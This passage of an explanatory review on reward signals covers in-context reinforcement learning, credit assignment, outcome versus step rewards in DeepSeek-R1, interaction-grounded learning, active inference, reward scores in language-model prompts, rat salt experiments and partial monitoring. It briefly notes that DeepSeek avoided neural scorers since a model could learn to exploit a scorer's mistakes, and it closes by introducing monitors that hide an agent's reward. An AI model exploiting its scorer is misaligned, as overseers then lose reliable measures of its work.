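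The update rule here compared the model's chosen move with the correct one and did not use reward, which was only an input to the model. The goal still came from outside the model, because someone had to define the correct moves. With its weights frozen, the model earned close to the maximum return in new grids once its record contained a single reward.

Fang and Rajan examined the model's internal calculations to find out how it did this. In the grid, it combined the recorded moves into a map, calculated the direction from its position to the reward, and moved that way. It could take shortcuts through squares it had no record of. In the tree, it marked the recorded moves that lay on the path between the root and the reward. If its position was on that path, it used the marks to choose a branch. Otherwise, it moved back towards the root.

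They then set every reward in the record to zero. In the grid, the model's internal map stayed largely the same. In the tree, the model defaulted to moving towards the root. That is the correct move from nearly all of the 127 positions, but the reward is always at the tip of a branch, so the model would never reach it by only moving towards the root. The model could still represent the maze without reward information, but it needed that information to find the reward.

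Fang and Rajan's model did much of the computation for its moves while processing the record and stored the results alongside the recorded moves, rather than planning a route step by step when it chose a move. This calls for caution about Wang and colleagues' experiment, because a network's behaviour can look like planning when its internal calculations work differently. Fang and Rajan's model also learned from a walk it hadn't chosen, so their experiment can't show how well it would explore. They trained it specifically to use such records, which leaves open whether ready-made language models use rewards placed in their prompts. The next section discusses that question.

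### Credit assignment

After a reward arrives, an agent or its update rule has to determine which actions helped earn it. This is the *credit assignment* problem. It gets harder as episodes get longer, because more actions could have contributed.

An agent with frozen weights still faces this problem when it learns from a record of its own actions and rewards. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the problem helps explain why such agents sometimes get worse as they gather experience. The total reward after an action also depends on what happens later, so it is a noisy guide to whether the action was good.

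Their remedy is to train the agent to predict its future return and add each prediction to its record. The agent can then judge an action by the next reward plus the return predicted after it, instead of waiting for the full return. In one group of 20 simulated mazes, this raised the average return from 0.865 to 0.902, although results varied between mazes by more than this increase.

The problem is especially severe for language models, which may write thousands of words before anyone can check the answer. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so if we treat each answer as an episode, every token is an action.

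*Outcome supervision* scores only the final answer, while *process supervision* scores the steps that lead to it. The model usually doesn't see the step scores while it writes, because a person or program works them out afterwards and passes them to the update rule. These scores can help with credit assignment, but they can't help the model finish the current answer the way a reward after the first pull helps the lever agent.

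### Rewarding only the final answer

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model called R1-Zero with outcome supervision. The model received one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format, both of which a program could check.

For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. The training algorithm then gave each answer an *advantage*, a number that compares its reward with the rest of the group:

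advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 are correct. The correct answers get an advantage of about 1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training reinforces any blunders in a correct answer and discourages any good steps in a wrong one.

This crude method can still work because errors tend to average out. Suppose a model checks its work in half of its answers, and checking raises its chance of being correct from 20% to 40%. The average reward is 0.3, and answers with a check average 0.1 above that, while those without average 0.1 below. Training will gradually make checking more common, even though no one has rewarded it directly. But 60% of the answers with a check are still wrong, so it may take many examples for the benefit to show.

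If all 16 of the model's answers to a question are wrong, none is better than average, so the model learns nothing from that question. This happens about 7% of the time if the model has a 15% chance of getting each answer right, but 98% of the time if its chance is one in a thousand.

R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. Its answers also grew longer, and it checked its work and tried alternative approaches more often. This shows that a reward for the final answer can be enough to teach a model much better reasoning. But the model could already solve some of the problems before training, and a program could check its answers. Guo and colleagues don't report results for an otherwise identical model trained with step rewards, so we can't tell whether step rewards would have done worse.

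DeepSeek avoided using another neural network to score the answers or steps of reasoning tasks, because the model could learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which includes a case study of the project, lists further reasons why DeepSeek abandoned step rewards early. Steps in general reasoning were hard to define and to check for correctness, and the scoring model would have needed retraining.

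DeepSeek did reward one feature of the reasoning when training the later R1 model, the share of words in the intended language, because R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese. This slightly lowered performance but made the reasoning easier to read.

### Whether step rewards make learning easier

Some earlier evidence favoured process supervision. Lightman and colleagues (2023) asked people to check each step of solutions to mathematics problems and used their judgements to train a verifier, a model that assesses candidate solutions. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the improvement over outcome supervision at about 8%. However, the step labels were used to train the verifier, not the model that wrote the solutions.

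In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) asked whether an agent learning from a fixed collection of past episodes fundamentally needs more data when it sees only each episode's total reward. Their method finds the step rewards whose sums best match the recorded totals, then trains the agent as if the data had included those step rewards.

The lever machine shows how this can work. Suppose one episode had seven green lamps and a score of 7, and another had four green lamps and a score of 4. If green earns x and red earns y, then

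7x + 3y = 7 and 4x + 6y = 4,

so x = 1 and y = 0. We have recovered the reward for each colour from the totals alone. The episodes have to differ, though. If every episode had seven green lamps and a score of 7, a reward of 0.7 for both colours would fit just as well.

The data must also cover the actions that a new policy would take. Jia and colleagues measure this with a number C. For each state and action, they divide how often the new policy would reach that state and take that action by how often the policy that collected the data did so. C is the largest of these ratios. With high probability, the error in the new policy's estimated return is then at most of order

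√(H³C log R / N),

leaving out constants and a term for the level of confidence. H is the number of steps in an episode, R the number of possible reward functions under consideration, and N the number of recorded episodes.

C compares individual steps instead of whole episodes. Suppose the data come from an agent that chose each pull by tossing a coin, and the new policy always pulls left. The new policy pulls left twice as often at every step, so C is 2. But it produces the full sequence of ten left pulls 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as often, so a bound based on whole sequences would grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

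Learning from step rewards also requires data proportional to C in the worst case. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, apart from factors such as H³. They suggest any practical advantage of process supervision probably comes from the limitations of current algorithms. But H³ is a million when an episode has 100 steps, so step rewards could still save a lot of data without contradicting the theorem.

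The result is also less useful for language models. Jia and colleagues point out that when the state is all the text so far, the last state contains the whole sequence, so C can be as large as the ratio for whole sequences. The bounds for both kinds of supervision can then be enormous. The guarantee also covers only data collected in advance, whereas R1-Zero kept generating new answers during training.

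### Choosing what to reward at each step

Developers can produce step rewards without asking people to label the steps. A common method is to have a model finish the solution many times from a given step and record how often it gets the right answer. Jia and colleagues show that using this success rate directly as the step's reward can lead to the wrong policy.

For example, suppose a model chooses one of two methods for solving a problem and then carries it out. The familiar method works 60% of the time, whatever the model does next. The unfamiliar method always works when done properly and fails otherwise, but the model currently does it properly only 10% of the time. The model chooses each method half the time, so its overall success rate is 35%.

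| What the steps earn | Familiar method | Unfamiliar method, done properly |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate after each step | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 |
| Change in success rate at each step | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | −0.25 + 0.9 = 0.65 |
| Actual success rate | 0.6 | 1 |

Adding up the success rates ranks the familiar method higher, even though the other is better. Adding up the changes gives the correct ranking, because the intermediate rates cancel and each total is the actual success rate minus the initial 0.35. The same cancellation makes potential-based shaping safe. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding the change works in general, whichever policy the developer uses to finish the solutions.

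### A process reward that lowered the score

In *Beyond Reward Engineering*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a process reward while training a four-billion-parameter model to reason about long documents. Another language model judged whether the reasoning was coherent and combined information from the documents correctly. The researchers added this judgement to the usual reward for the final answer.

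The model's average score on seven benchmarks was 53.42 before training. After 50 training steps, it was 57.58 with the outcome reward alone and 56.29 with the process reward added. Adding the process reward lowered the score on six of the seven benchmarks and raised it slightly on the other.

Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons. The judge had no record of which passages contained the relevant evidence, so its scores may have been noisy. The outcome reward may also have been informative enough already, because the training questions were varied. The researchers had kept only questions that a larger model answered correctly in some but not all of its four attempts.

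The experiment shows that adding a process reward doesn't always help. It provides less evidence about credit assignment, because the judge assessed the reasoning as a whole rather than step by step. It also used only one small model and a short training run. Other researchers working on long documents often have annotations that mark the relevant evidence, which are a more reliable check on the reasoning than a judge's opinion.

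## Making a signal count as reward and not as one more observation

The lever agent can earn 8.6 lamps per episode from in-episode rewards, but only because it knows that a reward of 1 is better than a reward of 0. Someone has to build that knowledge in. We can see what happens without it by replacing the numbers with a blue light that comes on whenever the machine lights the colour the designer wants, and not telling the agent what the blue light means.

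### The blue light

Suppose the agent pulls left, the green lamp lights, and the blue light comes on. From then on, the agent can predict the blue light perfectly, because it always comes on with green and never with red. But the agent doesn't know whether blue marks success, which would mean the designer wants green, or failure, which would mean the designer wants red. Every later pull fits both readings equally well. If the agent initially considers both readings equally likely, a left pull is still worth 0.5, and the agent still averages five lamps of the wanted colour.

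The same would be true if the machine sent the digits 1 and 0 instead of a light.

Even a slight lean towards one reading would help. If the agent is 60% sure that blue marks success, and is right to be, then after the first pull it is 60% sure which colour the designer wants. Each pull of the better lever is then worth 0.58 lamps, which gives an average total of 0.5 + 9 × 0.58 = 5.72 lamps. The agent can't get this lean from observing the machine, because the machine behaves the same way under both readings.

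Suppose the machine now has ten levers and ten lamps. Each lever always lights its own lamp, and the designer wants only one of them. An agent that pulls levers at random sees the blue light about once in ten pulls, so random pulling succeeds 10% of the time if blue marks success and 90% of the time if blue marks failure. An agent built to assume that random actions mostly fail will conclude that blue marks success, find the lever that turns on the blue light, and keep pulling it.

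That assumption is the hardwired part, and it can be wrong. Suppose nine of the levers do something useful, and the tenth sets off a fire alarm and turns on the blue light. The agent again sees blue about once in ten pulls, decides that blue marks success, and then sets off the alarm on every pull.

### Interaction-Grounded Learning

Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a general method in *Interaction-Grounded Learning*. They had in mind devices that get a user's reactions but no numerical score, such as a prosthetic arm that has to learn its user's control signals, or a smart speaker that has to work out how each user shows pleasure or annoyance.

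In each round, the agent sees a context x, takes one of K actions and receives some feedback y. There is also a reward r, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, but the agent never sees it. The agent has to learn a policy π and a decoder ψ, which turns the feedback into a guess between 0 and 1 about the reward. Xie and colleagues prove that this is possible under three assumptions:

- The feedback carries information about the reward.
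- Given the reward, the feedback doesn't depend on the context or the action.
- Actions chosen at random have a low average reward.

The agent can't simply look for the policy and decoder that give the highest decoded reward, because a decoder that turns all feedback into a 1 would always win. Instead, it compares its policy with one that is known to be bad, such as acting at random. Let V(π) be the average true reward of a policy and V(π, ψ) its average decoded reward. The agent maximises

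V(π, ψ) − V(π_bad, ψ).

A decoder that always outputs 1 now scores zero. Since the feedback depends only on whether the action succeeded, a policy can change the average decoded reward only by succeeding more or less often. The objective therefore equals

(V(π) − V(π_bad)) × Δψ,

where Δψ is the decoder's average output after a success minus its average output after a failure. It is 1 for a perfect decoder and −1 for one that reads everything backwards.

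But a backwards decoder combined with a policy that always fails also gets a positive score, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. The table compares the two combinations on machines with reliable levers.

| Machine | Success rate of random pulling | Correct decoder, best policy | Backwards decoder, worst policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten levers, one right | 0.1 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | −0.1 × −1 = 0.1 |
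| Three levers, one right | 0.33 | 0.67 × 1 = 0.67 | −0.33 × −1 = 0.33 |
| Two levers, one right | 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | −0.5 × −1 = 0.5 |
| Ten levers, nine right (the fire alarm) | 0.9 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | −0.9 × −1 = 0.9 |

The method fails with two levers because the scores tie. The same happens on the original machine, where both combinations score 0.4. With a perfect decoder, the method works only if the best policy succeeds more than twice as often as the bad one. This is impossible when the bad policy chooses randomly between two actions, because a random choice always succeeds at least half as often as the best policy.

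The agent also needs enough data to tell the two scores apart. Early on, the backwards reading can score better by luck, and an agent that acted on it would repeatedly choose failure. The online version of the method therefore starts with a period of purely random actions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the length of this period is of order K²/η², where η is the margin by which the correct reading outscores the backwards one, so halving the margin makes the period four times as long.

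Xie and colleagues tested the method by having an agent name handwritten digits from pictures. The feedback was a picture of a 1 if the agent was right and a picture of a 0 if it was wrong. Nobody told the agent what these pictures meant. The training data came from 60,000 random guesses.

| What the agent learned from | Accuracy on the digits |
|---|---|
| The correct answer for every picture | 90.62% |
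| An explicit reward for each guess | 85.58% |
| A picture of a 1 or a 0 after each guess | 82.21% |

Performance was about three percentage points lower with decoded feedback than with an explicit reward. Results varied by more than four points between runs, so the true difference could easily be smaller or larger. The task also suited the method, since it had ten possible answers and only one was right.

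### Ten environments with the same feedback

Xie and colleagues proved that no method that decodes the feedback without considering what led to it can work in general. So an agent can't always sort the feedback into groups first and then decide which group is the reward, although that would have worked for the digits, because pictures of 1s and 0s are easy to separate.

The proof uses ten versions of the digit task, numbered 0 to 9. In version 3, the agent gets a picture of a 3 when it is right and a picture of one of the other nine digits, chosen at random, when it is wrong. The other versions follow the same pattern with their own numbers. Random guesses are right a tenth of the time, so 3s make up a tenth of the pictures in version 3. Each of the other digits makes up 9/10 × 1/9, which is also a tenth. The mix of pictures is therefore the same in all ten versions.

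A method that uses only the pictures must give them the same scores in every version. Suppose it gives 7s the lowest average score. In version 7, a right answer scores lower than a wrong one, so an agent that maximises this score will get every answer wrong.

The versions do differ in which guesses lead to which pictures. In version 7, an agent that names every digit correctly raises the share of 7s from 10% to 100%, while an agent that always answers wrongly raises the share of each other digit only from 10% to about 11%. The objective of Xie and colleagues captures this difference, but it still needs the assumption that random guesses mostly fail, because the same data would fit a task in which the aim was to avoid 7s.

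### Feedback that includes the action

Real feedback often depends on both the agent's action and whether it succeeded. Suppose a person thinks of a number, a computer displays a guess, and a scanner records the person's brain activity. The recording reflects both the number on the screen and the person's reaction to a match or mismatch. Xie, Saran and colleagues extended interaction-grounded learning to such cases in *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (2022).

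For each action, the method trains one function to predict the reward from the context and another to decode it from the feedback. Training pushes their outputs to match when the context and feedback come from the same round, and to differ when they come from different rounds. Without the mismatched pairs, the two functions could match perfectly by always outputting 0.

This procedure sorts the rounds into two groups but doesn't show which group contains the successes. If we reverse both functions, they agree just as well. A better algorithm wouldn't help, because every environment has a mirror image in which successes and failures are swapped but each action in each context still gets the same feedback. The agent can't tell the two environments apart, just as it can't tell what the blue light means.

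To settle which reading of the signal is correct, Xie and colleagues assume that for each action there is a policy whose success rate with that action is known to be clearly below or clearly above one half. Either works, but the designer must know which. Even a policy whose success rate is known to be either 0 or 1 is useless if nobody knows which of the two it is. On the fire alarm machine, if the designer told the agent that random pulling mostly succeeds, the agent would interpret the blue light correctly.

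Some feedback doesn't help the agent even with such a policy. If the feedback only repeats the context and the action, someone who knows the goal may be able to work out the reward exactly, but the agent learns nothing new. The green and red lamps are much like this, because the designer can see from them whether a pull succeeded, but the agent already knew how the levers worked. In most work on partial monitoring, which the next section covers, the agent knows from the start how feedback relates to success.

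### Reward as something the agent expects

Active inference seems to avoid the problem by doing without a separate reward signal. An active inference agent predicts what will happen and acts to make certain predictions come true. If reward is just an observation the agent expects, it will seek reward as it seeks anything else it expects, and it may not need a special instruction to increase reward.

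Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, examine the expectations that give such an agent its goal. The agent works with two probability distributions. Q is its prediction of the states that a policy will lead to, and it changes as the agent learns. P\*, the *preference distribution*, gives high probabilities to the states the agent is meant to reach, and it stays fixed. The agent favours policies with a low *risk*, which measures how far Q is from P\*:

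risk = Σ[s] Q(s) ln(Q(s)/P\*(s)).

The agent also favours policies that help it learn about its environment, but the lever agent already knows all the probabilities, so only the risk matters.

Suppose P\* gives green a probability of 0.9 and red 0.1. The left lever produces exactly these probabilities, so its risk is 0. The right lever has a risk of 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76, so the agent pulls left. If we swap the two numbers in P\*, the agent pulls right, although its predictions about the levers haven't changed. If P\* gives each colour ½, both levers have a risk of about 0.37 and the agent has no reason to prefer either. The preference distribution is therefore the agent's goal, and the designer has to supply it.

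Treating reward as an observation doesn't change this. Torresan and colleagues note that reward can become part of what the agent observes, and that several larger active inference systems work this way. In the blue light example, an agent whose P\* gives blue a probability of 0.99 will try to turn the light on, while one whose P\* gives it 0.01 will try to keep it off, even though both predict the light equally well.

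The word "expect" hides the difference between the two distributions. If P\* were an ordinary expectation, the agent would revise it whenever the blue light failed to come on. After enough failures, it would expect no blue light and no longer have a reason to seek one. P\* works as a goal because the design prevents the agent from revising it in response to this kind of evidence.

We can also turn a reward function r into a preference distribution by setting P\*(s) = e^r(s)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The risk then becomes

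risk = ln Z − expected reward − entropy of Q.

Z is the same for every policy, so the agent lowers its risk by getting more reward or by making the outcome less predictable, which raises the entropy.

Because of the entropy term, a preference distribution isn't quite the same as a reward function. Suppose a mechanic adds a lever that always lights green. If P\* gives green 0.9, the new lever has a risk of about 0.11, and the agent prefers the old left lever, which lights red one time in ten. An agent rewarded for green lamps would choose the new one. With a stronger preference for green, both agents choose the new lever. If P\* gives green 0.999, the new lever has a risk of 0.001 and the old one about 0.37.

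In either case, the designer has to say which outcomes the agent should seek. Torresan and colleagues conclude that specifying a preference distribution amounts to designing a reward function. They compare concentrated preferences to infrequent rewards, spread-out preferences to frequent rewards, and intermediate goals to reward shaping.

They also tested four preference distributions in a grid of nine squares, where agents had to get from one corner to the opposite one in four moves. Each agent ran for 200 episodes. Some agents had concentrated preferences and others had spread-out ones, and some had a separate preference for each step, which gave them intermediate goals. All ten agents with concentrated preferences and intermediate goals reached the corner in every episode from the eighth onwards. Without intermediate goals, the success rate was usually at least 60%, but the agents learned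 more about the grid. The experiment didn't include agents with reward functions, so the comparison with reward design rests on the argument, not these results.

A preference distribution can mislead an agent much as a badly chosen step reward can. Suppose P\* gives the goal square 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01 at every step. A route the agent knows well passes through three other squares and then reaches the goal, so its risk is 3 × 4.6 + 0.1, or about 13.9. If the agent has no idea where another route leads, it spreads its prediction evenly over the nine squares, and the risk is about 1.9 per step, or 7.6 over four steps. The unknown route therefore looks better than the one that reaches the goal. Torresan and colleagues saw this effect in agents without intermediate goals, which sometimes rated failing routes above successful ones.

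### Scores in a language model's prompt

Networks trained to use reward inputs can learn from them with their weights frozen, as described in the previous section. Most language models were not trained this way, but their training text contains many examples of good work receiving high scores, so they might treat a score in the prompt as something to increase.

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, found evidence that they do. A model attempted the same task many times. Before each attempt, its prompt listed its earlier attempts and their scores, with each score labelled "Reward". The prompt also told the model either to try something different or to build on its highest-scoring attempts, and in the most successful version these instructions alternated.

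One task was the Game of 24, in which the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. GPT-4.1 produced the solutions and, with a different prompt, scored how likely each step was to lead to 24. After 50 attempts, it had solved 90% of the problems at least once. Taking the best of many independent attempts solved 49%, and two methods that used written criticism instead of scores solved 47% and 44%.

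To check whether the scores mattered, Song and colleagues set them all to zero in one test. In another, they removed the scores and asked only for different answers each time. Performance fell when the reward was absent. They also examined components of a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, and found that the attention of 29% of them correlated with the scores, when about 5% would be expected by chance.

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They also showed each model its own earlier attempts, but changed the scores in more ways. In one version, they reversed the scores, so the best attempts had the worst scores. In others, they randomized the scores or left them out.

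On two sets of programming problems and on ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments, Qwen-3.5-9B improved over repeated attempts whether the scores were true, random, missing or reversed. It did about as well with random or missing scores as with true ones. With reversed scores it did slightly worse on the programming problems, but still much better than with no earlier attempts. A model that pursued the scores should have done badly when they were reversed.

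Kwon and colleagues then gave six models the same five earlier attempts and changed only the scores. True scores did better than no history, random scores and reversed scores alike in only 14 of 360 model-problem pairs. This count is a crude measure because it treats a tie with random or reversed scores as evidence that the scores don't matter, and ties are likely on problems that a model nearly always or nearly never solves.

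A more direct test measured how likely the model was to repeat an earlier program. Showing it the lowest-scoring program, without a score, raised the average log-probability of that program's tokens by 0.416, making each token about 50% more likely. Adding the true low scores reduced the increase to 0.360, and labelling this program as the best raised it to 0.474. The scores therefore shifted the probability in the right direction, but by at most about 14% as much as seeing the program did.

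The order of the attempts mattered more. Moving the best program to the end of the list raised the share of answers that copied it from 3.0% to 13.2%. Labelling every attempt a failure lowered the rate of copying from the list only slightly, from 30.5% to about 27%. The model produced matching programs 16.3% of the time without seeing the list. Jumbled attempts helped as much as intact ones, but attempts at a different task did not help. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the models mostly imitate what they see.

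The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement.

| | Song and colleagues | Kwon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the main tests | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters and smaller commercial models |
| Earlier attempts shown | As many as fit in the prompt | Five or ten |
| Scores | Often beside the step that earned them | One total for each attempt |
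| Changes to the scores | Set to zero or removed | Reversed, randomised or removed |
| Measure when testing the scores | Best result so far | Average result |

The task alone can't explain the difference, because both studies used ScienceWorld. Instructions may not explain it either, since Kwon and colleagues report that telling the models to explore, exploit or reason about the rewards had little effect. Larger models may make better use of scores, and Kwon and colleagues didn't test any with more than 100 billion parameters. Putting a score beside the step that earned it also makes credit assignment easier.

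Some of the effect that Song and colleagues found may come from their comparisons. When they removed the scores, they also removed the instruction to build on the best attempts. Setting every score to zero removes information and also labels successful attempts as failures. Reversing the scores in their setup, with the same models and instructions, would be a better test.

The prompt can also make the scores redundant. A programming problem describes what the program should do, so the model can often judge an earlier attempt without a score. The lever agent has no such description. In an experiment closer to its situation, Song and colleagues had a model try to reproduce the abstracts of papers published after its training data ended. Each score measured how much of the real abstract the attempt captured. The model kept improving over 200 attempts, while methods that chose the best of many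 attempts or relied on written criticism soon stopped improving.

A language model can use a score as a reward, but labelling a number "Reward" doesn't guarantee that it will. A developer who relies on scores in a prompt can test whether the model is using them this way by reversing them. If the model's behaviour hardly changes, something other than the scores is guiding it.

### Rats that had never needed salt

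Animals must also have some way to tell good outcomes from bad ones. Tolman and Honzik's rats already wanted food when they found it in the maze, so that experiment couldn't show where the food's value came from. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) created a need their rats had never had.

Whenever one metal lever came out of the wall, a tube squirted a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. The 12 rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

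The researchers then injected the rats with drugs that mimic a lack of sodium. The next day, they presented the salt lever without any salt. The rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it the first time it appeared, even though they had never lacked sodium before and the salt solution had disgusted them whenever they tasted it. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change. When they tasted the salt later that day, they showed signs of enjoying it, such as licking their paws. Once their sodium levels had recovered, the lever lost most of its attraction.

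An agent that values a cue by averaging what has followed it would have kept away from the lever. Its experiences with the lever, at least 50 of them, had all been bad, so it would have needed to taste the salt again before changing its behaviour. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, argue that the rats must have learned that the lever predicted a salty taste, not just something bad. They add that the rat's bodily state must also give the predicted taste a new value.

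In Robinson and Berridge's model of the change, a cue's value is its learned value plus a term for the state of the brain and body. Suppose the salt lever's learned value is −2, and the term is 0 in a healthy rat and 5 in one that lacks sodium. The lever's value then rises from −2 to 3 when the rat runs short of sodium. The term can't apply to every cue, or the sugar lever would have become more attractive too. The rat needs to know which lever goes with salt, and something has to connect salt with the lack of sodium.

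*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* describes one way to make a signal count as reward, which is to give a reinforcement learning agent a drive function that tracks how far the body is from its healthy state. Suppose the healthy sodium level is 10, a mouthful of salt adds 3, and the reward is the reduction in the distance from 10. The same rule then makes salt rewarding or punishing depending on the current level. At a level of 10, the salt raises the level to 13, so the reward is −3. At a level of 6, it raises the level to 9, which reduces the distance from 4 to 1, so the reward is 3.

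To behave like the rats, an agent would have to apply this rule to a taste it only predicts. If it could learn about reward only from rewards it had received, its predictions would still be based on the bad experiences.

The experiment is good evidence for built-in evaluation. The rats couldn't have learned from experience that salt is good for an animal short of sodium, so evolution probably supplied the rule. The salty taste is like the blue light, and the rat's sodium level determines whether it counts as good or bad. But no salt arrived during the crucial test, so the rats were acting on the value of a predicted outcome rather than a reward they had just received. This is more like a utility function with a hardwired dependence on bodily state than a separate reward channel.

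The effect may also depend on whether the animal is responding to a cue or repeating an action. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* reports similar findings in which rats short of sodium drank a bitter or sour liquid that had once been mixed with salt, before tasting any salt in that state. But Robinson and Berridge cite other experiments in which rats did not repeat actions that had once produced salt until they had tasted it again while they needed it. They suggest that the difference is the presence of a distinctive cue, such as the lever, which can itself become attractive. A rat may therefore be drawn to a cue for salt before it has learned that salt is worth working for.

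## Deciding whether the agent sees its reward

Rats short of sodium approached the salt lever before any salt arrived, so an animal can act on a reward it has not yet received. An artificial agent can act without ever receiving its reward. A designer must therefore decide both what determines the reward and whether the agent gets it as an input.

Suppose the designer of the lever machine already wants green lamps to light. The designer can work out that "always pull left" lights the most green lamps and install that policy. The reward here is a score for the agent's design, and the finished agent doesn't need it.

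This also works for an agent that has to adapt, as long as its observations contain the missing information. If the designer will choose the colour later and show it on a card, they can install a policy that follows the card, and the agent will do well without seeing a reward.

An agent can learn without seeing its reward if its observations carry information about the reward and its design links the two. It can also improve if something outside it, such as an update rule, receives the reward and changes the agent accordingly. Without either, it has no way to learn what is rewarded. If two possible goals lead to the same percepts under every policy, an agent of fixed design will behave the same way under both, so it can do well under both only if one policy suits both.

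### Partial monitoring

Partial monitoring is the theory of agents that don't see their success but, unlike agents that don't know what their feedback means, know how their feedback relates to it. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (Antos, Bartók and colleagues, 2011) describes it as a repeated game. In each round, the learner picks an action and an opponent picks an outcome. One table gives the learner's loss for each combination, and another gives the feedback it receives. The learner knows both tables, but after each round it sees only the feedback.

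The learner's *regret* is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single action in hindsight. The smallest regret a learner can guarantee over T rounds grows in one of four ways. The third column below omits constants and logarithms.

| Class of game | Growth of regret | After a million rounds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | 0 | One action is best whatever happens |
| Easy | √T | 1,000 | Tasting apples before selling them |
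| Hard | T^(2/3) | 10,000 | Asking a user to label emails |
| Hopeless | T | 1,000,000 | Two levers with uninformative feedback |

Antos and colleagues proved this for nearly all games with two outcomes. Later work extended it to every finite game, and Zhang and Tewari (2023) state the full theorem in *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback*. In every class except the last, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

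In the easy example, an orchard can sell or taste each apple. Selling a rotten apple costs 1. Tasting a healthy one also costs 1, because the orchard can no longer sell it. Only tasting reveals whether an apple was rotten.

In the hard example, a program sorts emails into spam and legitimate ones, and it can ask the user for the correct label. Each mistake carries a penalty of 1, and so does each question. Asking is the program's only source of information, but apart from the information it provides, it is never the best action.

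A rough calculation shows why the emails are harder. Suppose the outcomes are random and one action is better than another by an average of ε per round. Finding out which is better takes about 1/ε² informative rounds. Each tasting earns the orchard at most ε less than selling, so the total loss from learning is at most about 1/ε² × ε = 1/ε. Each request earns the email program a fixed amount less than a guess, so its total loss from learning is about 1/ε², up to a constant factor.

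The learner could instead avoid this loss and risk losing εT by sticking with the worse action. The worst ε makes the two losses equal. For the orchard, this ε is 1/√T, which gives a regret of about √T. For the emails, it is 1/T^(1/3), which gives a regret of about T^(2/3).

### Observability

To choose between two actions, a learner needs only the difference between their losses. It can estimate this difference if there is a rule f that assigns numbers to feedback so that the numbers add up correctly under every outcome x:

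Σ[k] f(k, feedback from action k under x) = loss of i under x − loss of j under x.

Only pairs of *neighbouring* actions matter. Each action in such a pair is best for some mixes of outcomes, and the two tie for best on the border between those mixes. A game is globally observable if a rule exists for every neighbouring pair. It is locally observable if each rule needs feedback only from the two actions and any others that tie with them on the border. Apart from trivial games, which have no neighbouring pairs, locally observable games are easy, games that are only globally observable are hard, and the rest are hopeless.

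For the emails, the rule can count the user's answer "spam" as −1, "legitimate" as 1 and all other feedback as 0. The result is the loss from guessing spam minus the loss from guessing legitimate. But the rule depends on asking the user, which is never among the best actions, so the game is hard.

No such rule exists on the repaired lever machine, where left always lights green and right always lights red. The outcome is the colour the designer wants, and the lamps are the only feedback. Each lever lights the same lamp whatever the designer wants, so any rule gives the same total under both outcomes. But left's loss minus right's loss is −1 if the designer wants green and 1 if the designer wants red.

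If the designer wants the same colour throughout, a learner that tosses a coin before each pull has an expected regret of 500 over 1,000 pulls, and no method can guarantee less. If the designer adds a light that the learner knows means success, the learner can see whether each pull succeeded, and the game becomes easy.

The difficulty depends on the goal as well as the feedback. Zhang and Tewari studied programs that rank items, as search engines do, and find out only whether the top k items were relevant. If the goal is to get as many relevant items as possible into the top n places, regret grows like √T even when k is 1. If higher places count for more, as in the common measure discounted cumulative gain, regret grows like T^(2/3) unless the feedback covers all the items or all but one.

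This is because the first goal doesn't depend on the order within the top n, so the program can rearrange those items to put a doubtful one first, where it will get feedback, without hurting its performance. Under the second goal, moving a doubtful item to the top hurts its performance.

Many standard methods explore by choosing actions that might turn out to be best. They fail in hard games because they never choose an action that is informative but certainly not best. Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause (2023), in *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making*, show that a method called information-directed sampling has nearly the best possible worst-case regret in all four classes. In each round, it picks the random mix of actions with the lowest value of

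(estimated regret)² / information gained.

Suppose guessing has an estimated regret of 0.1 and gives no information, while asking has an estimated regret of 0.5 and gives one unit. If the program asks with probability q, the ratio of squared estimated regret to information is (0.1 + 0.4q)²/q, which is lowest when q is ¼. If the estimated regret of guessing falls to 0.02, the best q is 1/24. The program therefore asks less often as this estimate falls, without a preset schedule.

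### When the supervisor leaves the room

Partial monitoring doesn't model how an agent's actions in one round often affect which rewards it will see later. A *monitored Markov decision process* models this by adding a monitor, which shows or hides the agent's reward at each step. The environment produces the reward in both cases, and the agent's goal is to maximise the sum of all rewards, including hidden ones.

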